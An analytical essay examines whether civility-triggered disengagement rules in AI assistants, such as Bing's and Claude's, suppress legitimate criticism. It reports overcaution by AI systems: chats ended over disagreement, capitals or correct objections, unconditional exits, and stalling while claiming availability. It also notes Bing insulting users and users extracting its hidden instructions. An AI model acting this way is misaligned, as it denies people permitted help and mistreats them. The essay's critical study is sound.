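# Do civility-triggered disengagement rules in AI assistants suppress legitimate criticism of powerful actors?

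## What a disengagement rule is and how anger reaches it

A disengagement rule is an instruction or policy under which an AI assistant warns a user, withdraws from a conversation or ends it because of how the user behaves. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could end conversations as early as 2023. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, gave two of its models the same ability in August 2025, and its 2026 usage policy also forbids sustained and needless abuse of its models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presented the feature mainly as a precaution with little downside, in case models have welfare that abuse could harm. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) judged that Bing's version was probably meant to keep the chatbot from producing controversial text.

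People who complain about a landlord, an agency or an employer are often angry, and some now ask an AI assistant for help with the complaint. A disengagement rule written for abusive users may apply to them too, and so may suppress legitimate criticism of powerful actors. A powerful actor is a government, official, company or other body with substantial control over the critic's circumstances or over public life. Legitimate criticism is a complaint or judgement about an actor's conduct, however rude, that makes no threat and denies nobody equal standing. Suppression means making criticism harder to form, send or get answered, intentionally or not.

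The question has no yes-or-no answer, because disengagement ranges from a remark about tone to a closed account, and some of the mechanisms that trigger it operate regardless of whom the user is angry at. The evidence is also indirect, since no published study appears to have measured the suppression itself. Researchers have measured how often models leave conversations and how often detectors mistake harmless text for abuse, and anyone judging the effect on critics has to infer it from those rates.

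### Three test messages

Three invented cases illustrate the differences. In message A, a tenant writes to a general-purpose assistant: "The bastards at the housing authority have left us without heat for five weeks. Help me write a complaint they can't ignore." In message B, an author writes to an assistant about the company that built it: "You people are thieves. You took my novels to make this thing and now you charge me to use it. Help me say so in an open letter." In case C, a user calls the assistant stupid and worthless in message after message, asks for nothing and ignores every offer of help.

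The assistant receives the hostile words in all three messages. Their target, the person, institution or system under attack, is a third party in A, the assistant's maker in B and the assistant itself in C. A and B are both legitimate criticism under the definition above. C criticises nobody with power, so a rule that ended only conversations like C would suppress very little legitimate criticism. The worry is about rules meant for C that also end conversations like A or B. B is the more awkward case because its "you" could mean the company or the software, and because the company its author attacks also wrote the rule.

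Real conversations blur these lines, because much of the abuse that assistants receive starts as a complaint about the product. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reported an analysis by the company Searchable of millions of anonymised messages that US users sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. About a third of users had insulted a chatbot at some point. Some 52% of the hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstanding, and another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. These are a vendor's figures, so the exact shares should not carry much weight, but academic work points the same way. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, taken from public sites where people try out and compare models. Word patterns for insults, threats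 and similar hostility matched 0.84% of users' opening messages and 1.25% of their twelfth messages, which is consistent with frustration building up. Attempts to override the model's rules were most common at the start. A user who looks like C by the twelfth message may therefore have begun with a fair complaint about the company's product.

### From a calming reply to a closed account

The mildest response is de-escalation, in which the assistant tries to calm the user without ending the conversation. It might acknowledge the frustration or redirect the user to the task ("let's get the dates of the heating failure down first"). *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots that talked with people who had posted toxic comments online. In 21% of the conversations, participants swore, dismissed the bot or tried to break its restrictions. The bots generally kept a calm tone and continued to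 invite reflection, which sometimes brought the conversation back on course, though many participants gave up. The bots' approach also seems to have affected hostility, which appeared in 29% of conversations in the first wave and 11% in the second, after the researchers changed the approach.

Soothing words alone may do little to calm users. Zeng and colleagues found hostile language in 3.16% of user messages sent right after the assistant apologized, compared with 1.66% of those sent after other replies. In a sample they checked, more than half of the actual apologies deflected the problem without fixing it. The comparison is observational, and hard conversations produce both apologies and anger, but the association held after several controls, including one for earlier hostility from the user.

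Next, the assistant gives a warning or sets a boundary, such as offering to go on helping if the insults stop. After that, it may withdraw. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this whole sequence on eight models in July 2026. Each model went through 48 scripted conversations of five user messages, half in English and half in Chinese. Each script opened with a harmless request for code, facts, a plan or some writing, then moved through frustration and insult to sustained abuse of the assistant. The researchers distinguished a "hard" ending, in which the assistant states unconditionally that it will not continue, from a "soft" withdrawal, in which it steps back but leaves a way to resume.

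At the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a hard ending in 24 of 48 conversations, while four of the eight models never did. Claude Fable 5 was among those four. It objected to the user's tone in 47 conversations and said in all 48 that it remained available, but it did visible work on the task in only 7. Grok 4.5 did some work in 44. An assistant can therefore say it is available and still stop helping. If it promises the tenant in message A help later but drafts nothing, the tenant is no closer to having a written complaint. The experiment has two limits here. The insults were aimed at the assistant, as in C, though the user also had a real task. The researchers also recorded only what the models wrote, so the results don't show whether an app would then have closed the session.

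An assistant can close a session only if the product gives it a feature for doing so. In the version Anthropic announced in 2025, the user cannot send more messages in the ended conversation but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message to branch off from the old one. Anthropic reserves the feature for when several attempts at redirection have failed or the user asks to end the chat. Other designs include a temporary block, a step between ending one chat and banning the person. Ensign and colleagues describe Auren, a companion app built on Claude, in which the model can choose how long to block a user, with longer blocks for repeated or serious offences.

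The most severe step is a penalty on the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists warnings, throttling, limits, suspension and termination as possible responses to a suspected violation of any of its rules. Sood (2026) reported in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that ending the chat would remain the main response to abuse of the model itself. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that figure covers every kind of violation and predates the rule on abusing models, so it doesn't show how often users lose accounts for rudeness.

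### Two kinds of trigger

A disengagement rule can be triggered by a separate toxicity classifier or by the assistant's own model. A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be seen as rude, disrespectful or abusive, and the product acts when the score for the user's message passes a threshold. When the assistant's own model makes the judgement, it follows an instruction about when to stop. Bing seems to have used both methods. Ensign and colleagues cite Microsoft's account of an automated classifier, as well as an instruction, known from text that users posted online, to stop responding when in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". Users complained that the chatbot ended conversations too often.

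A classifier costs little to run and is consistent, but it scores wording, which may reveal little about a message's target. Zeng and colleagues tested this by running two detectors over the same 1.5 million user messages. One was a list of word patterns designed to catch hostility addressed to the assistant and attempts to coerce it. The other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scored each message without the rest of the conversation. Agreement between the pattern list and the classifier's harassment and hate labels was 0.12 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then had a language model check 223 messages that only the classifier had flagged for harassment or hate. Of these, 18 (8.1%) attacked the assistant, and most of the others asked it to write something toxic.

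The pattern list also did poorly with swearing. Of 78 sampled messages that matched its profanity patterns, the checking model accepted 9 as users swearing at the assistant. Message A would count as an error under that standard, because the tenant swears about somebody else. A product that ended chats based on such scores would probably have trouble telling A from C, although the study did not look at complaints against institutions as a group.

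The assistant's own model sees the whole conversation, so it can in principle recognize that the tenant is angry at a third party and is making a request. It may not act on this, and how the exit works seems to affect whether it leaves. Ensign and colleagues gave models three ways to "bail", their word for choosing to leave a conversation when given the option. The model could call a software tool, print a set phrase, or answer a question, inserted after each of its replies, about whether it wished to continue. The method substantially changed which prompts led a given model to leave.

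The researchers found that models ended some conversations for reasons unrelated to abuse, including messages in capital letters, talk of writer's block, and users correctly pointing out a mistake. They think developers should not reinforce these patterns. Exits over capital letters and correct objections bear directly on critics, who may well write in capitals and sometimes identify real mistakes.

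### What a critic can lose in a private chat

Arguments about censorship usually concern public speech, where removing a post deprives the speaker of an audience. A private chat has no audience, but there are several other ways disengagement could suppress criticism there.

A critic whose assistant disengages may lose help with writing a complaint. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites observational and experimental evidence from Sang and Bae that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT, and *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) looked for AI-assisted writing in 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards them to banks and lenders for a response. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) cites legal language, questions of jurisdiction and strict time limits as barriers to complaining, and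 presents a chatbot built to prepare complaint letters for Indian consumers and guide them through escalation. The loss matters less to a novelist, who can write an open letter unaided, than to a tenant with a deadline and little practice at official prose, who may send nothing.

A long conversation can also hold the record of a dispute, including dates, drafts and reference numbers. Anthropic lets users branch off from an ended chat, which largely addresses the risk of losing this record, but users might still lose access to it if their account is suspended.

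Softening is harder to notice because the assistant keeps helping. For example, a tenant asks for a complaint about five weeks without heat and gets a polite letter about "delays in restoring service". A calmer letter might well work better, and the tenant might prefer it. Softening becomes suppression when it removes the accusation or the facts and the tenant did not choose that.

A complaint can also go unanswered. If message A is sent to a chatbot that the housing authority runs, the conversation may be the complaint, and if the chatbot ends it, nobody at the authority deals with the heating. This is probably the most serious form of the problem, because the powerful actor then controls both the conduct and the channel for objecting to it.

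Finally, users who have heard that an assistant ends rude conversations may censor themselves, either by toning down what they write or by not raising the matter at all. Server logs would not show a message that was never sent. Self-censorship and softened text are plausible effects of disengagement rules, but the case for either currently rests on inference.

### False positives and base rates

A rule's effect on critics depends heavily on the false positive rate and the base rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that a detector wrongly flags. The base rate here is the share of all conversations that are abusive.

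Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations with one message each, and 100 of them are abusive, a base rate of 1%. A detector catches 90 of those and has a false positive rate of 2%, so it also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless conversations. Of its 288 flags, 69% are wrong. With a base rate of 10%, about 17% of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

A base rate near 1% is plausible. After correcting for their detectors' errors, Zeng and colleagues estimated that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90% of their messages, counting coercion as well as insults. However, the conversations came from test sites in 2023, and the researchers warn against applying the figure to ordinary use. The estimate is compatible with Searchable's figure of a third of users, which is the share of people who have ever sent a hostile message rather than the share of messages that are hostile.

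Ensign and colleagues examined 8,319 cases in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, preferred to leave, and found that 1,852 of them (22%) were plain misunderstandings. For example, the model had treated the question about leaving as one more piece of text to translate. The 22% is a share of exits, so it can't be used as the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless conversations the model would have cut short.

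The overall false positive rate can also be low while the rate for one group is high. Suppose that 200 of the 9,900 harmless conversations in the example are angry complaints like message A, and that 99 of the 198 wrong flags fall on this group. The overall false positive rate is still 2%, but it is almost 50% for the angry complainants and about 1% for everyone else. The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens next. If the flag leads to a calming reply, the tenant reads an extra sentence and gets the letter. If it ends the chat, the tenant has to start again, and if it closes the account, the tenant may also lose the drafts.

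## What the published rules say, from Bing in 2023 to Claude in 2026

Whether a disengagement rule applies to the tenant in message A or the author in message B depends largely on its wording. Six details matter to a critic: what behaviour triggers the rule, whom the behaviour must target, how long it must last, whether the assistant must give a warning, what the penalty is, and what recourse the user has afterwards. A rule about cruelty to the assistant does not apply to the tenant, who is angry at a housing authority, but a rule about "tension" might. Requirements of persistence and warning protect people who lose their temper once, and good recourse reduces the harm of a mistaken exit.

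How a rule works also depends on the kind of document it appears in. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation, and the model usually follows it. A usage policy is part of the company's terms of service, and the company can enforce it against an account. Companies also explain their rules in announcements, which may narrow a rule without changing its text.

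### Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers in February 2023. Within days, users were posting long conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In one widely shared exchange, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and told the person correcting it that he had not been a good user. Microsoft said that long sessions could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited each chat to five exchanges.

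Microsoft did not publish Bing's instructions for ending conversations. Users got the chatbot to repeat them, and the versions they posted differ. Under one version, Bing had to stop replying and end the conversation whenever it disagreed with the user. The version Ensign and colleagues cite has a broader trigger, "confrontation, stress, or tension".

Both triggers describe a state of the conversation that can arise without the user doing anything wrong. The man who disagreed with Bing was right that the year was 2023, so under the reported rule the chatbot's own mistake would have been enough to end the chat. The reported wording also required no persistence or warning. The penalty was mild because users could start a new chat at once, although it carried nothing over from the old one.

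A Bloomberg reporter tried the restricted chatbot later that month and found that polite questions about the product could end a conversation. When the reporter asked how it felt about being a search engine, Bing replied that it preferred not to continue. It also ended the chat when the reporter asked about calling it Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it. The test shows an assistant closing the conversation when its maker's product was the subject, which is the situation of the author in message B. It is too small to show how often this happened, or whether an instruction or a classifier was responsible.

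Microsoft seems to have accepted that Bing was withdrawing too readily. In early March 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, said an update had significantly reduced how often it refused to reply for no apparent reason.

### Claude's power to end chats, August 2025

Anthropic's 2025 rule was much narrower. It let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end chats in the consumer apps in "rare, extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive user interactions". In tests before release, Anthropic had found that Opus 4 showed apparent distress when users sought harmful content, such as sexual material involving minors or help with terrorism, and tended to end such conversations in simulations. Because the rule covers harmful requests as well as abuse, a polite user who kept asking for such content could lose the chat. Being rude while making an ordinary request would probably not be enough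 to end it.

The rule is demanding because several attempts at redirection must fail first, and there must be no hope left of a productive exchange. The tenant in message A gives Claude a productive task from the first line. Claude is also directed not to end a chat when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, which could matter to people who complain during a crisis. The announcement does not mention a warning that the chat is about to close, though a user would have seen several attempts to redirect the conversation.

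Anthropic called Claude's ability to end conversations an ongoing experiment and invited feedback from users surprised by its use. It expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature, "even when discussing highly controversial issues", but gave no figures to support this. A reporter for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* tried to get Claude to end a conversation, but it kept chatting. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a rule meant for extreme cases.

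### The prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

The system prompt for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had a lower threshold. Willison (2026) compared it with the prompt for the model's successor, Fable 5.1, in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. The Fable 5 rule applied when a person became "abusive or unkind to Claude over the course of a conversation". Claude was to stay polite and could end the chat when mistreated, after giving a single warning.

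"Unkind" is a much weaker word than "abusive". A user who tells Claude three times that its draft is useless has arguably been unkind to it, and may also be right. The published prompt did not repeat the condition that several redirections must fail first, so in principle Claude could respond to unkindness with one warning and then end the chat. But the prompt covered only unkindness to Claude, not to a landlord or a minister, so message A fell outside the rule. It also allowed Claude to end the chat without requiring it to. Fable 5 never ended a conversation outright in the scripted test by Guey and colleagues.

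For Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed the warning and the exit from the published prompt. It instead tells Claude that it deserves respectful engagement and need not apologise when someone is unnecessarily rude. Claude should avoid becoming submissive under abuse and should "acknowledge what went wrong, stay on the problem, maintain self-respect". This is better for a user with a complaint about the product, because it directs Claude back to the problem that caused the anger. It is also a plausible remedy for the deflecting apologies that Zeng and colleagues found. The effect depends largely on how Claude interprets the accompanying advice against "surrender", since a user who has caught a real error is entitled to have Claude concede it.

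Claude could still end a chat. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about this, the model described two uses. If a user asks to end the chat, Claude first confirms that the user understands no more messages can follow. If a user is persistently abusive or harmful, Claude tries several times to redirect the conversation, then gives a clear warning that names the problem, and leaves only if the behaviour continues. Claude said the app adds these rules after the published prompt, in a separate block of instructions for the exit tool.

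A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, because models sometimes invent them. This account matches the main points of Anthropic's 2025 description and adds the warning that the description lacked. If it is accurate, the rule in force for Fable 5.1 is more protective than the published rule for Fable 5. But Fable 5 may have had a similar unpublished block all along, in which case the change of prompt made less difference than it appears to. Outsiders cannot settle this from the published text. They have even less evidence about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where Claude can also end conversations, because Anthropic does not publish its system prompt, as Willison notes.

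### The usage policy of November 2026

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced a new rule on abuse of its models, along with changes on influence operations, elections and high-risk uses. The new policy, which took effect on 12 November, prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models." The same section also prohibits bullying people, promoting self-harm and sharing intimate images without consent.

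The target is explicit, and "sustained" means the conduct must persist. "Needless" is harder to apply because it requires judging the user's reasons. Anthropic's announcement, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, helps somewhat by limiting the ban to extreme cases in which users repeatedly act cruelly "with no discernible purpose". It also exempts dark creative themes, model testing, and common forms of user frustration and pushback.

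These exemptions protect most people who might worry about the rule. Swearing at Claude after it has ruined an afternoon's work is frustration, and calling its maker a thief is at least pushback. However, the exemptions appear in the announcement but not in the policy. A user who reads only the policy finds the 12-word clause and has to guess how much "needless" excludes. Dellinger (2026), in *Anthropic Moves Us One Step Closer to Making 'Clanker' a Slur*, wrote that the policy page did little to clarify what counts as abuse and asked Anthropic to explain. The company had not replied when the article appeared.

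A general sentence near the top of the policy sets out the possible account penalties, which range from a warning to termination. Anthropic needs only to suspect a violation, and the policy doesn't require it to start with a warning. Davies (2026), in *sticks and stones and chatbots*, quotes the announcement's description of ending chats as "the primary enforcement mechanism", where "primary" leaves room for other penalties.

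Recourse is generous after a closed chat, as it was in 2025, but not after a ban. The policy forbids a banned person to return through a new account or someone else's, and it describes no appeal, although Anthropic has offered a separate appeal form for disabled accounts. A mistaken ban would therefore harm a critic far more than a mistakenly closed chat. Wojcik (2026), in *Calling Claude a clanker probably won't cost you your account*, searched the web on 28 November and found no published report of anyone losing an account under the clause. The search was quick and the rule was only 16 days old, so this is only mildly reassuring.

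The rule may work differently where people use Claude through another company's product. The policy covers developers who build on Claude and their end users, but the announcement names only Claude.ai and Claude Code as places where Claude can end a conversation. On Wojcik's reading, only the general sentence about warnings and suspensions applies to products built through the API, the interface developers use. If so, the mildest penalty, ending the conversation, is missing where a critic may be talking to a company's or an agency's own chatbot. A developer worried about losing access to Claude might also add a stricter filter of its own, though that is conjecture.

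Another line in the same section could affect critics more than the one about cruelty to models. Anthropic prohibits using its products to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals". Message A attacks an institution, so this line doesn't apply to it. But if the tenant named the authority's director and asked for a post that would shame them into restoring the heat, the literal wording would prohibit the request. The line states no exception for officials or executives, whom people often shame for good reason. It is evidently meant to prevent harassment, and no known case involves a complaint about an official, but someone who checked only the new clause would miss this line.

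### How the press reported the rule

Reports about the penalty conflicted. According to a headline in The Decoder, being mean to Claude could now get an account suspended, but Sood noted that the available wording did not explicitly mention bans. The reports differed because the prohibition and the penalties are in different parts of the policy. Wojcik checked the headlines against the text and found that the articles themselves were more careful, since they quoted Anthropic's limits. The word "clanker", a mocking name for AI used in several jokes about the rule, appears in neither the policy nor the announcement.

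Much of the other coverage was about whether a chatbot can be hurt. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* treated the idea as absurd. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* described a large debate about attributing human qualities to AI. In *Anthropic Is Banning 'Cruel' Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot*, Prada (2026) wrote that protecting a chatbot raised questions about how the technology industry treats people.

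The coverage matters for suppression because users respond to the rule they have heard about. Someone who has seen only a headline about suspended accounts, and doesn't know about the exemptions for frustration and pushback, may think that one angry message puts years of saved conversations at risk. Nobody appears to have measured whether users changed what they wrote after October 2026.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

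The other large developers' policies have dealt mainly with abuse of people. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, barred the assistant from abusing users unless they asked for it, for example by requesting a comic roast. That rule gives the assistant no general permission to stop talking to a rude user. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has barred content that harasses, bullies or insults others. The acceptable use policy of xAI, which makes Grok, has focused on harm to people and property and on respect for the product's safeguards. None of these documents contained an equivalent of Anthropic's clause on cruelty to models, though all three companies revise their policies often.

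An assistant can end a conversation even if no published rule provides for it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's hard endings in the test by Guey and colleagues show. The model may have learned to do this in training, and users can't read a rule learned that way. Published rules are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant withdraws, and a critic of Gemini would have no clause to cite in a complaint about these endings.

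Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has endorsed the principle behind Anthropic's rule. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, quotes him as writing that "cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok". The article is hostile to Musk, and Novak contrasts this concern with the harm he believes Musk's cuts to the US government did to people.

### The three messages under each rule

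The table gives the most natural reading of each text. Nobody has tested these messages on the products, and a model can be stricter or more lenient than its instructions.

| Rule | A: tenant angry at the housing authority | B: author angry at the assistant's maker | C: repeated insults and no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, reported instructions, 2023 | Probably continues, though "stress" leaves room for an exit | Likely to end without warning | Ends, possibly at the first insult |
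| Claude, announcement of August 2025 | Continues | Continues | May end after several failed redirections |
| Claude Fable 5, published prompt | Continues | Continues at first; a warning is possible if Claude takes "you people" to include itself | May end after one warning |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompt plus exit instructions as Claude described them | Continues | Continues | May end after several redirections and a warning |
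| Anthropic's usage policy, from 12 November 2026 | Outside the clause on cruelty | Outside the clause while the purpose is visible | Within the clause; a closed chat is likely and an account penalty possible |

A rule that covers only abuse aimed at the assistant is unlikely, as worded, to suppress the tenant's complaint in Message A. The remaining danger is that a model or classifier misapplies the rule.

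Message B is safe under the later Claude rules mostly because its author wants a letter. Suppose instead that the author had no task and returned every evening to write that the company stole the novels and that the machine is a thief's tool. This would still be legitimate criticism, but it would also be sustained and partly aimed at the model. Whether it has a "discernible purpose" depends on whether protest addressed only to software counts as one. Anthropic's exemption for pushback suggests it should. But the assistant has to decide during the conversation, and a request for help is much easier to recognise than a protest.

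The same wording creates some doubt about message C, since such a user may have begun with a fair complaint about the product. If nobody resolved that complaint, the frustration exemption would apply, but an assistant that considers only the last few messages will miss the complaint and see abuse without a purpose.

### Reasons for letting an assistant leave

Anthropic says its main reason is the possible welfare of its models, though it is highly uncertain about their moral status. Robert Long, a philosopher who leads the AI welfare organisation Eleos AI, defended the decision in *Why it makes sense to let Claude exit conversations* (2025). He argued that people can support the feature without believing that Claude is conscious, as long as the possibility deserves some weight and the precaution has little downside.

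The argument depends on its estimate of how much the precaution harms users. That estimate is reasonable for Claude.ai, where a user can reopen the matter within seconds. The harm is greater if the user loses an account, or if the chat was the only way to reach an institution. A precaution that is justified in a general-purpose app may therefore be unjustified in a complaints service, even for someone who gives the model's possible welfare the same weight in both.

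Davies objects that the possibility of cruelty is a design choice. He says Claude has no nervous system and knows the world only through its input, and Anthropic decides how it processes that input. He would tell Claude in the system prompt that words can never hurt it. If Anthropic really thinks Claude might have feelings, he argues, it has a duty to spare Claude pain from such predictable messages. He anticipates the reply that any consciousness in Claude would be emergent and beyond Anthropic's control, but he answers that Anthropic cannot say this because alignment also depends on being able to shape what emerges.

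The objection is good, but it proves less than Davies wants. A company could control how a model behaves, as alignment requires, and still be unable to tell whether a line in a prompt had changed an experience or only the model's reports of one. Someone who accepts this might keep the exit as a second precaution. Davies's proposal would still appeal to the critic, since an assistant that isn't troubled by insults has less reason to leave.

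The welfare argument gives a reason to let Claude end a conversation when a user abuses Claude, but no obvious reason to end one with a tenant who swears about a housing authority. The 2025 findings also lend little support to a threshold as low as "unkind", because Opus 4's apparent distress arose mainly when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after it had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them.

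Another reason for a ban is that people who practise cruelty on something that talks like a person may become crueller to people, much as Kant argued about the mistreatment of animals. This argument does not depend on the model feeling anything, so someone who doubts that models are conscious can still accept it. Novak reports that Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, does not believe language models are conscious but thinks the prohibition is probably a good idea.

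This rationale is more worrying for critics because it isn't naturally limited to abuse of the assistant. If the aim is to improve people's habits of speech, the tenant's "bastards" calls for correction as much as an insult to Claude does. The argument also depends on the empirical claim that rudeness to chatbots spreads to how people treat each other, and a company relying on that claim should give its users evidence for it. Even good evidence wouldn't establish that a private company should train its customers' manners.

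The remaining reason is product safety, which probably explains Bing's rule best. Anthropic also mentions that letting Claude end conversations has some relevance to alignment and safeguards. The aim is legitimate, since a model under pressure may give dangerous answers as well as embarrassing ones. But a company that wants to avoid embarrassing output has an incentive to end conversations about itself, and the person who sent message B cannot tell from a closed chat whether the company was preventing harm or avoiding the subject.

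## What civility asks of a critic

A disengagement rule that uses words such as "abusive" or "unkind" assumes a standard of civil behaviour, and philosophers disagree about what that standard is. The Blog of the APA (2024), a philosophers' blog, discussed Stephanie Wilkinson, a restaurant owner who in 2018 asked President Trump's press secretary to leave. She was civil to a degree if civility means politeness, but the case for calling her civil is weaker if it means taste and refinement. She was entirely civil by the definition of the political theorist Michael Walzer, who identifies civility with obeying the law.

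The choice of definition matters just as much for an AI assistant. A rule against rudeness covers the tenant in message A and the author in message B, while a rule against denying people equal rights covers neither, but does cover some people who write very politely.

### Respect that others can recognise

Cheshire Calhoun (2000) argued in *The Virtue of Civility* that the function of civility is to communicate moral attitudes. A civil person shows respect, tolerance or consideration in ways the other person will understand. Treating someone well is not enough. In one of Calhoun's examples, a man carefully walks around his neighbour's lawn while sarcastically telling the neighbour not to worry about his "precious grass". He respects the neighbour's wishes but is still uncivil.

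In Calhoun's account, social convention determines which signs count as civil, so a person can be uncivil without meaning to be. Convention also limits the duty to be civil, since nobody owes a civil response to a view once a society has firmly settled that it is intolerable.

On this view, the tenant who writes "bastards" in message A has displayed no disrespect to the housing authority, because the authority never sees the chat. The same word in the finished letter would be uncivil. An assistant could therefore advise the tenant about the letter's tone without treating the tenant as having misbehaved. Message C is harder to classify. Calhoun's civility responds to some morally important fact about the recipient, and people dispute whether any such fact holds for software. Society also has no settled norms about insulting software.

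Love (2017), in *Civility*, objected that a society's code can be wrong. He imagined Mina, who lives under a dictator. Her neighbours expect every guest to bless the dictator on entering a house. Mina cannot do so in good conscience, so she bows to her hosts and thanks them. Under Calhoun's account, she is uncivil, although she acted out of respect. Love proposed instead that people are civil when they dispute others' ideas in ways that respect the intrinsic worth of the people who hold them.

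Love's version leaves more room for conscience but less for anger. It rules out all name-calling, even against views that a whole society rejects, so it would forbid both "bastards" and "thieves". His main practical argument is that insults make it harder for opponents to understand each other, but his evidence is largely his own experience. A company that adopted this standard would penalise a way of speaking that comes more easily to some people than to others. Talisse noted in *Democracy, Civility, and Semantic Descent* that any conception of civility sets limits that have political effects, and that critics think the popular conceptions favour the way socially advantaged people communicate.

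### Public reasons and the bare minimum

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), John Rawls describes a "duty of civility" that has little to do with manners. Officials and candidates fulfil it when they justify their positions on fundamental political questions with reasons that they think other citizens could reasonably accept as free and equal people. *Duty of civility* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, notes that ordinary citizens have the duty too and fulfil it partly by holding officials to it. Rawls insisted that the duty is moral and not legal, because a legal duty would be incompatible with freedom of speech.

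The duty also applies only to public political argument, above all by judges, officials and candidates. Rawls accepted the need for "full and open discussion" in what he called the background culture, which includes churches, universities and clubs. A private chat with an assistant seems to belong there. A five-week heating failure, however serious for the tenant, is also hardly a fundamental political question. Rawls's account therefore gives no reason to penalise any of the three test messages, and anyone who cites his "duty of civility" to support a rule about tone has misread him.

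In *Mere Civility*, Teresa Bejan looks for the minimum people need to keep disagreeing. She draws on seventeenth-century writers on religious toleration, who recognised that prosecuting incivility was often hard to distinguish from persecution. The Immanent Frame's *Power and civility* (2017) summarises the three positions she compares. Thomas Hobbes proposed "civil silence", in which people who differ live together by giving up open disagreement. John Locke's "civil charity" allows disagreement but requires people to give up some of their differences. Bejan prefers the position of Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island, who required only "mere civility", a minimal and sometimes contemptuous observance of the local rules of respectful behaviour.

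Bing's reported instruction to end a chat after any disagreement resembled Hobbes's solution, because it imposed civil silence on the user. If mere civility were the standard, the assistant would only have to judge whether the conversation could continue. It plainly can in A and B, because both users are asking for help, but probably not in C, where the user ignores every offer.

Messina (2022) replied to Bejan that mere civility may earn people toleration but isn't enough for constructive disagreement. That may well be true of citizens who hope to learn from one another. But a disengagement rule determines only who may keep talking, and mere civility seems sufficient for that.

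### Rude messages and intolerant ones

Calhoun and Bejan both tie civility to social rules about respectful behaviour. In *Democracy online*, Zizi Papacharissi (2004) separated civility from manners, defining politeness as etiquette and civility as respect for "the collective traditions of democracy". She considered a message uncivil if it threatened democracy or other people's rights, or if it stereotyped a social group.

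Papacharissi applied the distinction to Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. She took two discussions from each of ten political groups, 268 messages in all. Two coders marked a message as impolite if it contained features such as name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm or words in capitals. They found 59 impolite messages (22%) and 38 uncivil ones (14%). Of the uncivil messages, 21 were polite, including a long white supremacist manifesto. People who had been impolite often apologised afterwards, but people who had been uncivil never did.

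The sample is small and old, and some of the coding was very broad. Calling an opponent a "liberal" could count as a stereotype, and one man's description of people who complained about petrol prices as "SUV driving spoiled rotten consumers" was coded as one. A rule built on these categories would penalise much ordinary political name-calling.

Patrícia Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* (2022) distinguishes incivility from intolerance. She uses "incivility" for rude, insulting or profane expression, which is a matter of tone, so deleting the offensive words makes a comment civil without changing its substance. She uses "intolerance" for expression that attacks people or groups because of characteristics such as race, religion or sexuality, or that denies their rights. This is a matter of substance, and it can be worded politely or rudely.

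Rossini's team coded 12,330 comments on 157 political news stories that a large Brazilian news portal shared in 2015. The comments came from Facebook and the news sites. The coders classed 37.8% as uncivil and 7.8% as intolerant. Only some comments were both: 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant comments were civil in tone.

These figures show that a rule based on tone would be a poor way to stop intolerance. A filter that detected rudeness perfectly in 1,000 such comments would flag 378 of them, about 337 of which would be rude but not intolerant. It would also miss about 37 of the 78 intolerant comments. Improving the detector would not fix these errors, because they come from targeting rudeness instead of intolerance.

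Rossini also found that the odds of a comment giving reasons for its opinion were about 61% higher if it was uncivil and 21% lower if it was intolerant. This counts against the view that rudeness generally replaces reasoning, though the coders did not judge whether the reasons were good. The finding doesn't refute Love, who was concerned with how insults affect their recipients.

Rossini also concluded that intolerance tends to appear in homogeneous discussions, where it goes unchallenged, but this has weaker support because her statistical model showed no significant relationship between intolerance and disagreement. Moderators had also removed some comments from the news sites before she collected them, so the true rate of intolerance there may have been higher. She acknowledged that she did not test how either kind of comment affects people. The Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics'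 *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance* describes an experiment in four countries that addresses this gap by varying the tone of intolerant messages, the kind of intolerance and the group attacked.

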